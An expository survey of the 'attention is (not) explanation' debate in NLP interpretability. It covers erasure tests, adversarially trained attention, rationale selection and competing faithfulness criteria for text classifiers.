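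The pattern is reversed on Yahoo Answers. Serrano and Smith point out that words such as "basketball" identify a topic much more clearly than "like" or "love" distinguishes a rating of 8 from a 9. When a question contains several such topic words, the evidence is already spread across them without an encoder.

Later work supports the main explanation. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, passed each hidden state of a recurrent classifier through the final layer separately. In one example, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. When they trained the model to keep each hidden state close to its own word's vector, the probabilities for neutral words moved towards 0.5, which favours neither class, and shuffling the attention weights did more damage to the predictions. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the erasure test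 on LSTMs they had trained to have dissimilar hidden states, and decisions flipped much sooner than in ordinary LSTMs.

The finding that attention matches the gradient when there is no mixing is less secure. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words from the input of classifiers with five different encoders. When they deleted words in order of attention, they had to delete an average of 59% with BERT, 56% with an LSTM, 45% with a convolutional encoder and 41% with an encoder that processes each word separately, the same pattern as in 2019. But with that last encoder, they had to delete only 21% in order of the gradient and 17% in order of the product, so attention did much worse even without mixing. The averages include models with scaled dot-product scoring, which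 did worse than the additive scoring that Serrano and Smith used, and this may explain part of the difference.

### A heatmap printed over words

In most of the texts Serrano and Smith tested, erasing the largest attention weight did not change the model's classification, because hidden states at other positions contained enough of the same evidence. Suppose a recurrent model classifies a review as negative, and its heatmap has one dark cell, over "terrible". A reader could conclude that the classification depends on that word, but it would probably stay the same if that weight were erased. The word itself may still be essential, because the encoder may have copied its meaning into the neighbouring hidden states. In that case, deleting "terrible" from the text could change the classification even though erasing its attention weight does not.

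Softmax makes the picture look more decisive because it tends to produce a few large weights and many tiny ones. Serrano and Smith found that they often had to erase many of the tiny weights as well as the large ones to change a decision, and they conclude that the heavily weighted items were not the reason for it. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the tiny weights grow as the large ones are erased. It does show that the dark cells were not necessary for the decision. Listing everything that was necessary could mean listing hundreds of words, which would hardly help a reader.

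The dark cells may not even be over meaningful words. In the LSTMs that Mohankumar and colleagues studied, punctuation received 29% of the attention on Yelp and 34% on Amazon, but made up only about 11% of the tokens in each dataset. The researchers suggest that the hidden states at these positions summarize the surrounding text. If so, a dark full stop would accurately show where the model read from, but would not identify an important word.

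### Where the results apply

All of this concerns text classification. Serrano and Smith consider decision flips too coarse a measure for translation, because the model chooses from a whole vocabulary and almost any change might alter the output word. Results can also differ in question answering, where Mohankumar and colleagues found that even ordinary LSTMs' decisions flipped quickly, because their attention fell on the answer word in the passage and erasing it left the model unable to answer.

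Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, with additive scoring and a single head, and they note that lower layers or multi-head attention might behave differently. In their abstract, they call attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". That description fits their results better than their conclusion that attention, as a ranking, "fails to explain model decisions". In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) ran a similar removal test on large language models, measuring how well the model still predicted the text. Raw attention weights gave the worst of the four rankings they compared.

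## August 2019: Wiegreffe and Pinter reply

Yuval Pinter first replied to Jain and Wallace in a blog post on Medium titled "Attention is not not Explanation". He and Sarah Wiegreffe, both doctoral students at Georgia Tech, gave their August 2019 paper the same title. Wiegreffe had a personal interest in the question because she had worked on a 2018 system that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records and used its attention weights as explanations.

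Wiegreffe and Pinter argue only that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation, not that every heatmap explains a prediction. The double negative in their title, "Attention is not not Explanation", matches this claim exactly.

### From blog post to paper

Jain and Wiegreffe revisited the exchange in a joint talk in 2023. Pinter's post had complained that "explanation" can mean many things, including the story a person makes up afterwards to justify an action, which need not match what happened in the brain. Pinter also thought that rank correlation was not always the right measure and that the experiments lacked baselines. Pinter's last complaint was about the altered weights. The post argued that an attention distribution is "not a primitive", because a trained part of the model computes it, so replacing it at will changes the model.

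Sarthak Jain answered with a post of clarifications. He conceded that he and Wallace had assumed any explanation must be faithful and had not made this clear enough. He also accepted that a long tail of unimportant words can lower rank correlations. But he asked why anyone would expect attention weights to identify input words when an encoder mixes the words first. He also asked why researchers print heatmaps for a handful of examples if the whole attention model is the proper object of study.

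In a later revision of their paper, Jain and Wallace compared their two importance measures with each other, which supplied one of the missing baselines. They also explained in an appendix why they had held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. Their abstract still concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

By August the correlation results were no longer in dispute. In *Is Attention Explanation? An Introduction to the Debate*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note that Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with both the finding and the experiment behind it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thank Jain and Wallace for taking part in the online discussion and for releasing code that made the experiments quick to reproduce and modify. The remaining argument was about the alternative heatmaps.

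### Weights that no attention layer produced

In the models under dispute, the attention layer gives each hidden state hᵢ a score with the same small formula:

score of position i = u · tanh(W hᵢ)

After training, u and W are the same for every position in every text. Two positions with identical hidden states get identical weights. If the layer gives a high weight to a certain kind of hidden state in one review, it will tend to do so in the next.

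Jain and Wallace's search set the attention weights directly, without the layer that normally computes them. It could give 0.98 to one of two identical hidden states and 0.01 to the other, then do the reverse in the next text. The IMDb test set has 4,356 reviews with an average of 179 tokens, so the search could set around 780,000 weights separately, as long as each review's weights added up to one. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this is far too much freedom, and that detaching the weights from that layer removes the link that made people treat attention as an explanation. They argue that anyone who wants to study different weights should train a model that produces them.

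This is a good objection to treating the two heatmaps as equals, because the first comes from the model and the second comes from a search that used the model's final layer. The objection is weaker against the experimental result itself. The final layer receives only an average, with no information about how the weights were produced, so the swap does show that the answer for that text didn't depend on those particular weights. Nearly every intervention also puts a model into a state it would not have reached by itself. The search didn't establish whether a trained model could behave like this consistently, and Wiegreffe and Pinter designed an experiment to find out.

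### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second heatmap that fits it does not make the first one false. They write that "existence does not entail exclusivity" and argue that attention offers "an explanation, not the explanation".

The objection's scope depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that bases its rain forecasts on the anger of the god of thunder. An explanation that mentioned the god would be faithful but not plausible, and the system's designer would badly need it.

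The existence of alternatives hardly matters for plausible explanations. People have to judge whether an explanation is convincing, and Jain and Wallace did not ask any people. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede much of the point for faithful explanations. They call the demand for exclusivity "well-defined" there, and write that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention analysis doesn't tell us how the model got from input to output.

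People who borrow the argument tend to leave out that concession. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that assigns attention scores to the sentences of a court case. The researchers repeat that attention provides an explanation rather than the explanation, and infer that it gives at least partial transparency. They also remove the highest-scoring sentences and check whether the prediction changes. Their heatmaps depend on this test for support, because the argument about exclusivity shows only that a rival heatmap would not refute them.

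Jain had already responded to this objection in the clarifications. He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

A film review might contain both "terrible acting" and "what a waste of time", either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. Its heatmap might have a weight of 0.8 at "terrible". One can reply to Jain that the model did take 80% of its average from that position, and that a rival heatmap with 0.8 at "waste" describes a calculation that never took place. This is true, and it favours the original heatmap over the rival. But Jain was asking what caused the verdict, and the hidden state at "terrible" may reflect both complaints. There may not be a single answer, since the model could have used both phrases.

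### Whether the task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three conditions for attention to serve as a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well. Trained models that make similar predictions should not have widely different attention weights. The weights should also be useful outside the original network. They run four tests of these conditions, all on the LSTM classifiers that Jain and Wallace had used.

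In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced attention with a plain average by fixing every weight at 1/n for a text of n tokens. They trained the rest of the model as usual and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On AG News, where the task is to tell world news from business news, F1 was 0.964 with attention and 0.960 with the average. On Diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

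Wiegreffe and Pinter see little point in asking whether attention explains the predictions if a plain average does just as well. They therefore dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from the later experiments and kept Diabetes, Anemia, IMDb and SST. This matters for the earlier results because 20 Newsgroups was where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement between attention and feature importance.

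The test concerns the task rather than any particular model, because a classifier can come to rely on attention even if another classifier, trained without it, would do equally well. Someone who wants to know whether a trained news classifier's heatmaps mean anything would learn more from shuffling its attention weights.

### Variation between training runs

Neural networks start from random numbers, so two runs of the same training program produce somewhat different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained the same LSTM several times with different random seeds, which determine those starting numbers, and measured how much the attention distributions differed without any attempt to make them differ.

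This gives a baseline, which Jain and Wallace lacked, for judging the adversarial results. If two ordinary training runs already differ by a JSD of 0.3 on the same text, then a JSD of 0.3 between a model's attention and an adversarial distribution is not unusual, even though the maximum is 0.69.

Seed variation can also count against attention. Suppose two runs classify a review identically but put their largest weights on different words. Each heatmap might be accurate about its own model, but a person who wants to learn what made the review negative would get a different answer depending on the random seed.

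### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights carry any information about the words printed above them. They took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and put them in a much simpler model, which passes each word's vector through a small network separately and then averages the results using those weights. They kept the weights fixed and trained only the rest of the simple model.

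On Diabetes, the simple model had an F1 of 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, close to the full LSTM's 0.775. Only 319 of the 1,614 test patients have diabetes, and a model that labelled everyone diabetic would score 0.33, so 0.404 is a poor result. When Wiegreffe and Pinter let the simple model learn its own attention weights, it did better than with uniform weights but not as well as with the LSTM's.

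This is the best evidence in the paper for reading a heatmap over words. The LSTM computed its weights for hidden states, and contextualization could have moved the useful information to any position. If the weights had been one position off, like those in Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English matrix, the simple model would have averaged the wrong words. On this task, at least, many of the heavily weighted positions must have held words that help make the diagnosis.

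This test supports only limited conclusions. The LSTM read the whole summary before it computed the weights, so the weights can convey context. In "no history of diabetes", for instance, an LSTM can learn to put little weight on "diabetes". The simple model can't detect the negation, but it would benefit from the low weight. An F1 score also describes a whole dataset, so the weights may pick out useful words in most summaries without showing which words decided the LSTM's answer for one patient.

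### Training an adversary

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first while attending elsewhere. In place of the correct labels, training uses this loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

loss = TVD(adversary's prediction, base model's prediction) − λ × KL(α ‖ β)

Here α is the adversary's attention distribution for a text and β is the base model's. The first term penalizes different predictions. The second rewards different attention, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

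KL(α ‖ β) = α₁ ln(α₁/β₁) + α₂ ln(α₂/β₂) + … + αₙ ln(αₙ/βₙ)

The number λ sets how much weight the loss gives to divergence in attention relative to change in the prediction. If the base model has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words and the adversary swaps them, the divergence is 1.76. With λ at 0.001, that divergence subtracts about 0.0018 from the loss, so the swap lowers the loss overall as long as the predicted probability changes by less than 0.0018.

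Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this procedure has to find one set of parameters that works for all the texts. The adversary also has its own encoder and final layer, which can adapt to the new attention.

The table compares two versions of the second model on each dataset. With λ = 0, the model copies the base model's predictions and gets no reward for differing in attention. The other rows show the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD of more than 0.4.

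| Dataset | Version | F1 | TVD from base predictions | JSD from base attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | Plain copy | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | Adversary | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | Plain copy | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anemia | Adversary | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | Plain copy | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST | Adversary | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | Plain copy | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
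| IMDb | Adversary | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So adversarial attention can arise when a model with a working attention layer is trained, not only when someone sets the weights by hand, and the model loses essentially no accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this confirms Jain and Wallace's hypothesis for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and they say it should caution anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in the attention weights.

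The two papers disagree about how easy it is to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. In Jain and Wallace's experiment, the JSD often came close to its maximum of 0.69 while the prediction stayed within 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries lost more F1 as their attention moved further from the original model's. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.759 at a JSD of 0.494 and to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, which is worse than the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights. On IMDb, F1 fell more slowly and was still 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615 and 0.888 at 0.691.

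On SST, attention could diverge almost without limit from the base model's with little effect on the predictions. At a given distance from the base model's attention, uniform weights changed the predictions even less than the adversaries' weights did. A reader can hardly learn much from a heatmap of this model's attention, since the output depends so little on it.

For an IMDb review printed in the paper, Jain and Wallace's search moved all the attention weight to a single arbitrary word. The trained adversary could shift the weights only partway, and several words kept weights above 0.1.

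### Two ways to read one curve

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the divergence in attention. If the curve stays low until the divergence is large, attention is easy to manipulate, which counts against using it as a faithful explanation. If the curve rises early, even a modest change in attention reduces accuracy.

Most of the curves stayed low at first. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention scores are easy to manipulate. But they call the effect in Jain and Wallace's results "a considerable exaggeration", because those results lie well below the curves of the trained adversaries. The curve for patients with diabetes showed the clearest early rise. Jain and Wallace had found the same exception, and both teams attribute it to a few informative words in the records.

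The plots are less conclusive than this suggests. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe were offering a second reading, in which a quickly rising curve does not support attention as a faithful explanation. On this reading, the changes in prediction on the vertical axis are small in absolute terms, and attention varies a lot between random seeds. Neither reading is wrong, because nobody has set a standard for how much a prediction should change when attention changes by a given amount.

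### What the adversary's weights are worth

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversaries' weights to the simple word-level model, which performed poorly with them on Diabetes, SST and IMDb. The researchers conclude that in ordinary training the attention layer learns something real about which words matter, and that an adversary loses this information even while it copies the predictions.

Anemia was the exception, as the adversary's weights worked well there. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that the dataset leans towards positive examples, which tend to contain a handful of telling words, and that an adversary's attention is hard to shift away from those words. With the same λ of 0.001, the adversary's attention on Anemia had a JSD of about 0.58 from the base model's, compared with more than 0.61 on the other three datasets. That gap is rather small to explain the result by itself. The point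 about telling words seems more convincing, since a guide will work if it leaves even some weight on them.

The choice of λ makes the adversaries in this test more extreme than the ones in the table. On Diabetes, the adversary trained with λ = 0.001 had an F1 of 0.690. It had already lost much of its accuracy, so it is no surprise that its weights were a poor guide for another model. The IMDb and SST results are better evidence, because the adversaries there still scored 0.905 and 0.815.

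An adversary's heatmap can still be faithful to the adversary even if it is a poor guide to words. The adversary's encoder may have learned to carry the evidence to other positions, where its attention layer correctly picks it up. An experiment by Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, suggests this. They estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank (the most heavily weighted position in every text, then the second, and so on) share with the model's output. In LSTMs with additive attention, positions with larger weights tended to hold more information about the output, even when the attention was trained to differ as much as possible from the original.

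If that is right, a trained adversary and its base model are different models that reach the same answers in different ways, and each has a heatmap that fits how it works. The existence of one heatmap is then little evidence about the accuracy of the other. The printed words would still mislead readers, even though the adversary's heatmap would mark positions accurately. Wen and colleagues conclude only that the 2019 reply weakens the claim that attention is not explanation, without establishing that it is.

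Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and became sceptical of it for other reasons. An adversary that has to copy a model's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. The experiment may therefore underestimate how different the attention of an equally accurate model could be. They also point out that a high JSD can come from either a misleading heatmap or a second sensible one. They reported their results for completeness and chose not to draw many conclusions from them.

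Tutek and Šnajder agree with Jain and Wallace on one point. A model whose prediction stays the same when its attention changes may not be a bad model, but they think one whose prediction changes is easier to interpret, because fewer heatmaps are compatible with its answer.

### The joint talk of 2023

The organizers of the Big Picture Workshop, held at a language processing conference in December 2023, asked researchers who had published conflicting results to prepare talks together. Jain and Wiegreffe gave one of these talks. One of the organizers wrote in NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* that the talks were more nuanced than the usual one-sided presentations.

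The two teams had come to agree on a good deal. Both wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and each team's search method found adversarial attention, with varying success. They also agreed that different valid experiments can lead to different views of how useful a model's internals are. Because there is no true explanation to check a heatmap against, researchers have to persuade their audience that they are testing the right conditions.

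Jain and Wiegreffe also warned against careless analogies between machines and human behaviour. Attention is easy to compute, and pictures of it are easy to believe because they are "cognitively satisfying".

In the meantime the two had worked together on a different kind of model. It uses attention to select a set of words, discards the rest, and classifies the text from the selected words alone. This partly answers Jain's question about which cause the model used, because the classifier has no other input, but the picture still doesn't show what the classifier does with those words.

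Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be a faithful explanation for ordinary LSTM classifiers under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model. Anyone relying on a particular classifier's heatmaps therefore has to test that classifier. They also insisted that researchers test faithfulness and plausibility separately.

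## 2019 to 2026: what counts as an explanation, and when attention meets the standard

After the 2019 papers, researchers increasingly asked for which tasks attention explains a prediction, by what standard, and for whom. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the overall debate as ongoing, citing the 2022 survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues. According to the paper, explanation methods for images and graphs have a similar history, in which researchers introduce a method with appealing examples, experiments cast doubt on it, and later tests contradict one another. But some narrower questions about attention now have fairly good answers.

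### Tasks that need attention

The 2019 experiments mostly used classifiers that read a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that this explains much of their results. In such a classifier, a position's attention score depends only on its own hidden state and on learned parameters. The paper compares this to a gate, a part of a network that lets more or less of a signal through depending on the signal itself. When a model reads two texts, such as a passage and a question, the score of a word in the passage also depends on the question. In translation, a word's score also depends on the decoder's state.

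They trained recurrent models for all three kinds of task and replaced the attention weights with uniform, random or shuffled ones. Using uniform weights from the start of training tests whether the task needs attention, while switching to them after training tests whether the trained model relies on it. The table shows the change in points of accuracy, or of BLEU for translation.

| Dataset | Score with attention | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
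| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST (one text) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (one text) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (two texts) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The SNLI result shows only that this model's design depends on attention, not that the largest weight marks the reason for an answer. The second sentence reaches the final layer only through the attention weights, so uniform weights cut it off completely. Accuracy then falls to about 34%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

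Translation is a cleaner test because the decoder has other information, including the words it has already produced. A model trained with uniform attention weights still scores about 21 BLEU, while an ordinary model drops to about 2 if its attention is made uniform after training. The ordinary model has learned to depend on which source words it attends to.

In a further check, annotators judged whether the three words with the highest original weights were relevant to the prediction, and found that they were in 84% of the IMDB samples and 98.5% of the bAbI samples. These judgements show only that the heatmaps were plausible for both tasks. Shuffling the weights had a much larger effect on bAbI, where 24% of sampled predictions were correct instead of 98%, than on IMDB, where 84% were correct instead of 91%.

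Vashishth and colleagues go too far when they conclude that attention weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. If attention acted as a gate that let only "terrible" through, the weights would reveal a lot about why the model made a negative prediction. The heatmaps are unreliable because other hidden states often carry the same evidence, to an extent that varies from one single-text task to another. For single-text tasks, Vashishth and colleagues used only sentiment and news-topic datasets, leaving out the Diabetes records, where Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that attention helped.

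The gate argument doesn't apply to self-attention, where the weights for one word depend on the other words too. When the researchers shuffled the attention weights in BERT, extending the shuffle by one layer at a time, performance fell substantially even on tasks with a single input text.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that almost every explanation method will fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the missing part will matter. A critic who looks long enough will therefore find a counterexample, whether the method uses attention or gradients.

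Jacovi and Goldberg also point out the assumptions behind the usual tests. Training an adversary counts against a heatmap only if two models that make the same predictions must reason the same way. Searching for a second heatmap for the same text assumes that similar decisions have similar explanations. Erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false for a phrase like "not bad". They don't endorse these assumptions, but they think researchers should state them.

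Their alternative is to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. The 2019 results already suggest that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Attention did better on patients with diabetes than on film reviews, so a reader could reasonably trust the diabetes heatmaps more.

The proposal leaves open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough. There is probably no single threshold that suits every use. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate more error, because further tests will expose a false lead.

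### Who wants the explanation

Bastings and Filippova think the debate neglected the purpose of an explanation. In most of the papers, the implied user is a developer who wants a ranking of input words, and for that they recommend saliency methods such as gradients and deletion. Gradients are almost as easy to obtain as attention weights, since computing them takes one line of code and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients instead of simply using the gradients. They also cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where attention heatmaps began.

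Plain gradients have a weakness of their own, known as saturation. Suppose an output equals the input x up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, although removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, which represents a missing input, to the actual input:

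importance of x = (x − b) × average gradient between b and x

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/3, so the importance is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the change in the output. But the result depends on the baseline, and it is often unclear which vector should stand for a missing word.

Saliency methods can be unreliable too, but that doesn't make attention any better at ranking words. Chaszczewicz recounts a 2018 study in which researchers compared the saliency maps of a properly trained image classifier with those of one trained on random labels. For most methods the maps looked very similar, and only two methods fully passed the study's checks.

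A better reply is that people want to know more than how words rank. An attention weight is a number the model uses, and it shows which position one head read from, which a saliency score for the whole network can't show. Bastings and Filippova accept this point. They call studying the role of attention a perfectly justified research goal and allow that attention may be a useful explanation for a user with a different goal.

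Attention weights can also rank the hidden states they multiply in some models. Wen and colleagues found such a ranking in LSTMs with additive attention, but it was less reliable with scaled dot-product attention and failed when the weights were nearly equal. So even in a favourable case, the difference between weights of 0.31 and 0.29 is too small to interpret.

### How attention comes to favour telling words

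The largest attention weights often fall on words that a person would have chosen, although ordinary training doesn't reward a model for sensible heatmaps and developers can train one to show misleading attention. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) explains this by the order in which a model learns. Early in training the weights are nearly uniform, so the model works with a plain average of the words. It can still learn that "terrible" predicts a negative label, because the two often occur together. Attention then shifts to the words the model has learned to use.

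The gradient formula from the two-slot memory example shows why. Suppose the hidden state at "terrible" contributes −4 in a four-word review, where negative numbers favour a negative verdict, and the other three contribute 0. With uniform attention weights, the average is −1. Raising the attention score of "terrible" changes the average at a rate of 0.25 × (−4 + 1) = −0.75, while raising any other word's attention score changes it at a rate of 0.25 × (0 + 1) = 0.25. If the correct label is negative, training therefore raises the attention score of "terrible" and lowers the others.

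Snell and his co-authors show that a simplified translation model begins by learning much the same thing as IBM Model 1, a word-alignment method from 1993. This method keeps a table of input and output words, and each time two words occur in the same sentence pair, it adds 1/L to their entry, where L is the number of input words. For the pairs "das Haus"/"the house" and "das Buch"/"the book", the entries for "das" are 1 with "the" and ½ each with "house" and "book", so "house" makes up a quarter of the total. The entries for "Haus" are ½ each with "the" and "house", so "house" makes up half. The method therefore aligns "house" to "Haus" with a probability of ½ / (½ + ¼), or two thirds.

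To test the theory, the researchers trained models whose attention weights stayed uniform and measured how well each position alone would predict the correct output. They then checked how often the most heavily weighted position in an ordinary model ranked in the top 5% by this measure. It did so in 53% of cases on IMDB, 65% on 20 Newsgroups, 20% on SST, and 29% to 36% on three translation datasets. Chance would give 5% to 8%. What a model can learn without attention therefore predicts much, but far from all, of where attention ends up.

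A second experiment is more convincing because the theory predicted a surprising failure. The task was to copy sequences that each contained the same 40 words in a different order. Each word therefore occurred equally often with every other, so the model could learn nothing from co-occurrence. Some of the 20 training runs failed at this simple task. When each sequence used 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded.

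The theory assumes that information about a word stays mostly in that word's hidden state. In another experiment, a model had to detect whether a keyword occurred in a sequence of 40 words. At first, the hidden state at the keyword gave the strongest evidence. After long training with uniform weights, the last hidden state did, whatever word was there. Attention that followed the evidence would then highlight an irrelevant word. Almost all the paper's reviewers objected to the theory's assumption. The paper concedes that the assumption isn't strictly true but defends it as a useful approximation, like friction in engineering.

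The theory also fails when the attention weights are hard to learn. The same kind of model that learned to copy a sequence within 300 training steps never learned to rearrange one according to a fixed random pattern. Knowledge of individual words was equally available in both tasks, but reading from left to right is much easier for an LSTM than jumping between positions.

Even ideal attention weights may be low at the position with the best evidence. An example in the paper's appendix has three possible outputs, the first of which is correct.

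| Attention | Scores for the three outputs | Probability of the correct output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on position 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% |
| All on position 2 | 0, −10, 5 | 0.7% |
| All on position 3 | 0, 5, −10 | 0.7% |
| Half on position 2, half on position 3 | 0, −2.5, −2.5 | 86% |

Position 2 supports one wrong answer and position 3 supports another, but each rules out the answer the other supports. The best heatmap leaves position 1 blank and highlights positions 2 and 3, although either would be misleading on its own. Snell and colleagues say such cases are rare in real data.

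If their account is broadly right, a sensible-looking heatmap from an ordinary LSTM partly reflects which words go with which outputs across the training data. Heatmaps would then be more useful for learning about a dataset than for explaining one prediction.

### Making hidden states more distinct

Some researchers changed the model so that its attention weights would matter more. Mohankumar and colleagues, whose penalty on similar hidden states made LSTMs more sensitive to shuffled weights, also built a version that separates the states directly. It computes a new hidden state ĥ as usual and then removes the part that points in the same direction as m, the sum of the earlier ones:

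h = ĥ − ((ĥ · m) / (m · m)) m

Accuracy changed little on most datasets, but on the CNN questions it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the penalty and to 54.3% with the direct method. On one of the harder bAbI tasks, the direct method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 56.1%.

The penalty also moved attention towards more meaningful words. Punctuation's share of attention fell from 29% to 3% on Yelp and from 34% to 14% on Amazon. The researchers then trained a separate program to find a short selection of words from which each classifier could still predict accurately. On SST, these words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the one trained with the penalty, even though the second selection was shorter.

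Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models. They preferred the new model's heatmaps in 62% of the SNLI samples, 72% of the Yelp samples and 99% of the samples from the simplest bAbI task. These preferences show only that the heatmaps became more plausible. The erasure and shuffling tests are better evidence of faithfulness.

Even hidden states that point in completely different directions can each contain information from other words in the sentence, so the labels on the heatmap may still be wrong. Making the states distinct also produces a new model, whose heatmaps can't explain the decisions of the ordinary LSTM it replaces.

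### Selecting words before classifying

In 2020, Jain and Wallace, who wrote "Attention is not Explanation", and Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote "Attention is not not Explanation", published a joint paper that avoids the labelling problem, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train a BERT model on full texts and use it to score every word. They then train a second BERT model on only the highest-scoring words. The scores come from either gradients or attention. The attention scores are the weights from a marker at the start of the text, averaged over the heads of the next-to-last layer.

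The table gives F1 on the test data when the second model sees only the top-scoring words.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Words chosen by attention | Words chosen by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

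Attention was the better selector on most of these datasets. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared more scoring methods in the same framework, and a scaled version of attention was one of the two best. So attention can work well for finding useful words, whether or not it faithfully explains the model. Jain and colleagues stress that their method does not need faithful scores.

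The method guarantees that the second model used only the words the first model chose, because it received no others. It doesn't show how the second model used them, such as whether it combined "not" and "bad" correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't readily show why the first model chose those words.

The second limitation is serious because the first model has read the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information. For example, a selector could keep only "the" from every positive review and only "a" from every negative one. The second model could then classify the reviews perfectly, and it would have used only the selected word, but the explanation would be worthless. In the 2020 method, the first model trains without any feedback from the second, so training doesn't reward such a code, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

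The paper also tested whether people could classify texts from the selected passages. People classified 92% of the film reviews correctly from continuous passages, compared with 84% from random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, the passages that the second model relied on were hardly more helpful to people than random ones, with 69% correct compared with 65%. People reached 87% on that dataset with passages that other people had chosen.

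### When criteria of faithfulness disagree

Selecting words first ensures that the chosen words are enough for the prediction. Someone might instead want to know whether the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency measures the first property as the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model sees only the selected words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures the second as the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order.

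Suppose a model gives the review "not good, just awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two one-word explanations of this prediction.

| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "awful" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
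| "not" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In a negative review containing both "awful" and "not good", sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the words differently without either measure being wrong. Sufficiency tests whether a word supports the verdict by itself, so it ranks "awful" above "not", which is weak evidence alone. Comprehensiveness tests how much the verdict changes when a word is removed, so it ranks "not" higher. Removing "awful" changes little because "not good" remains, whereas removing "not" leaves "good" to count against "awful".

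Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but highlighting a word doesn't specify a claim about the model. An evaluator has to choose a claim, decide which changes to the input should test it, and justify both choices by how the explanation will be used.

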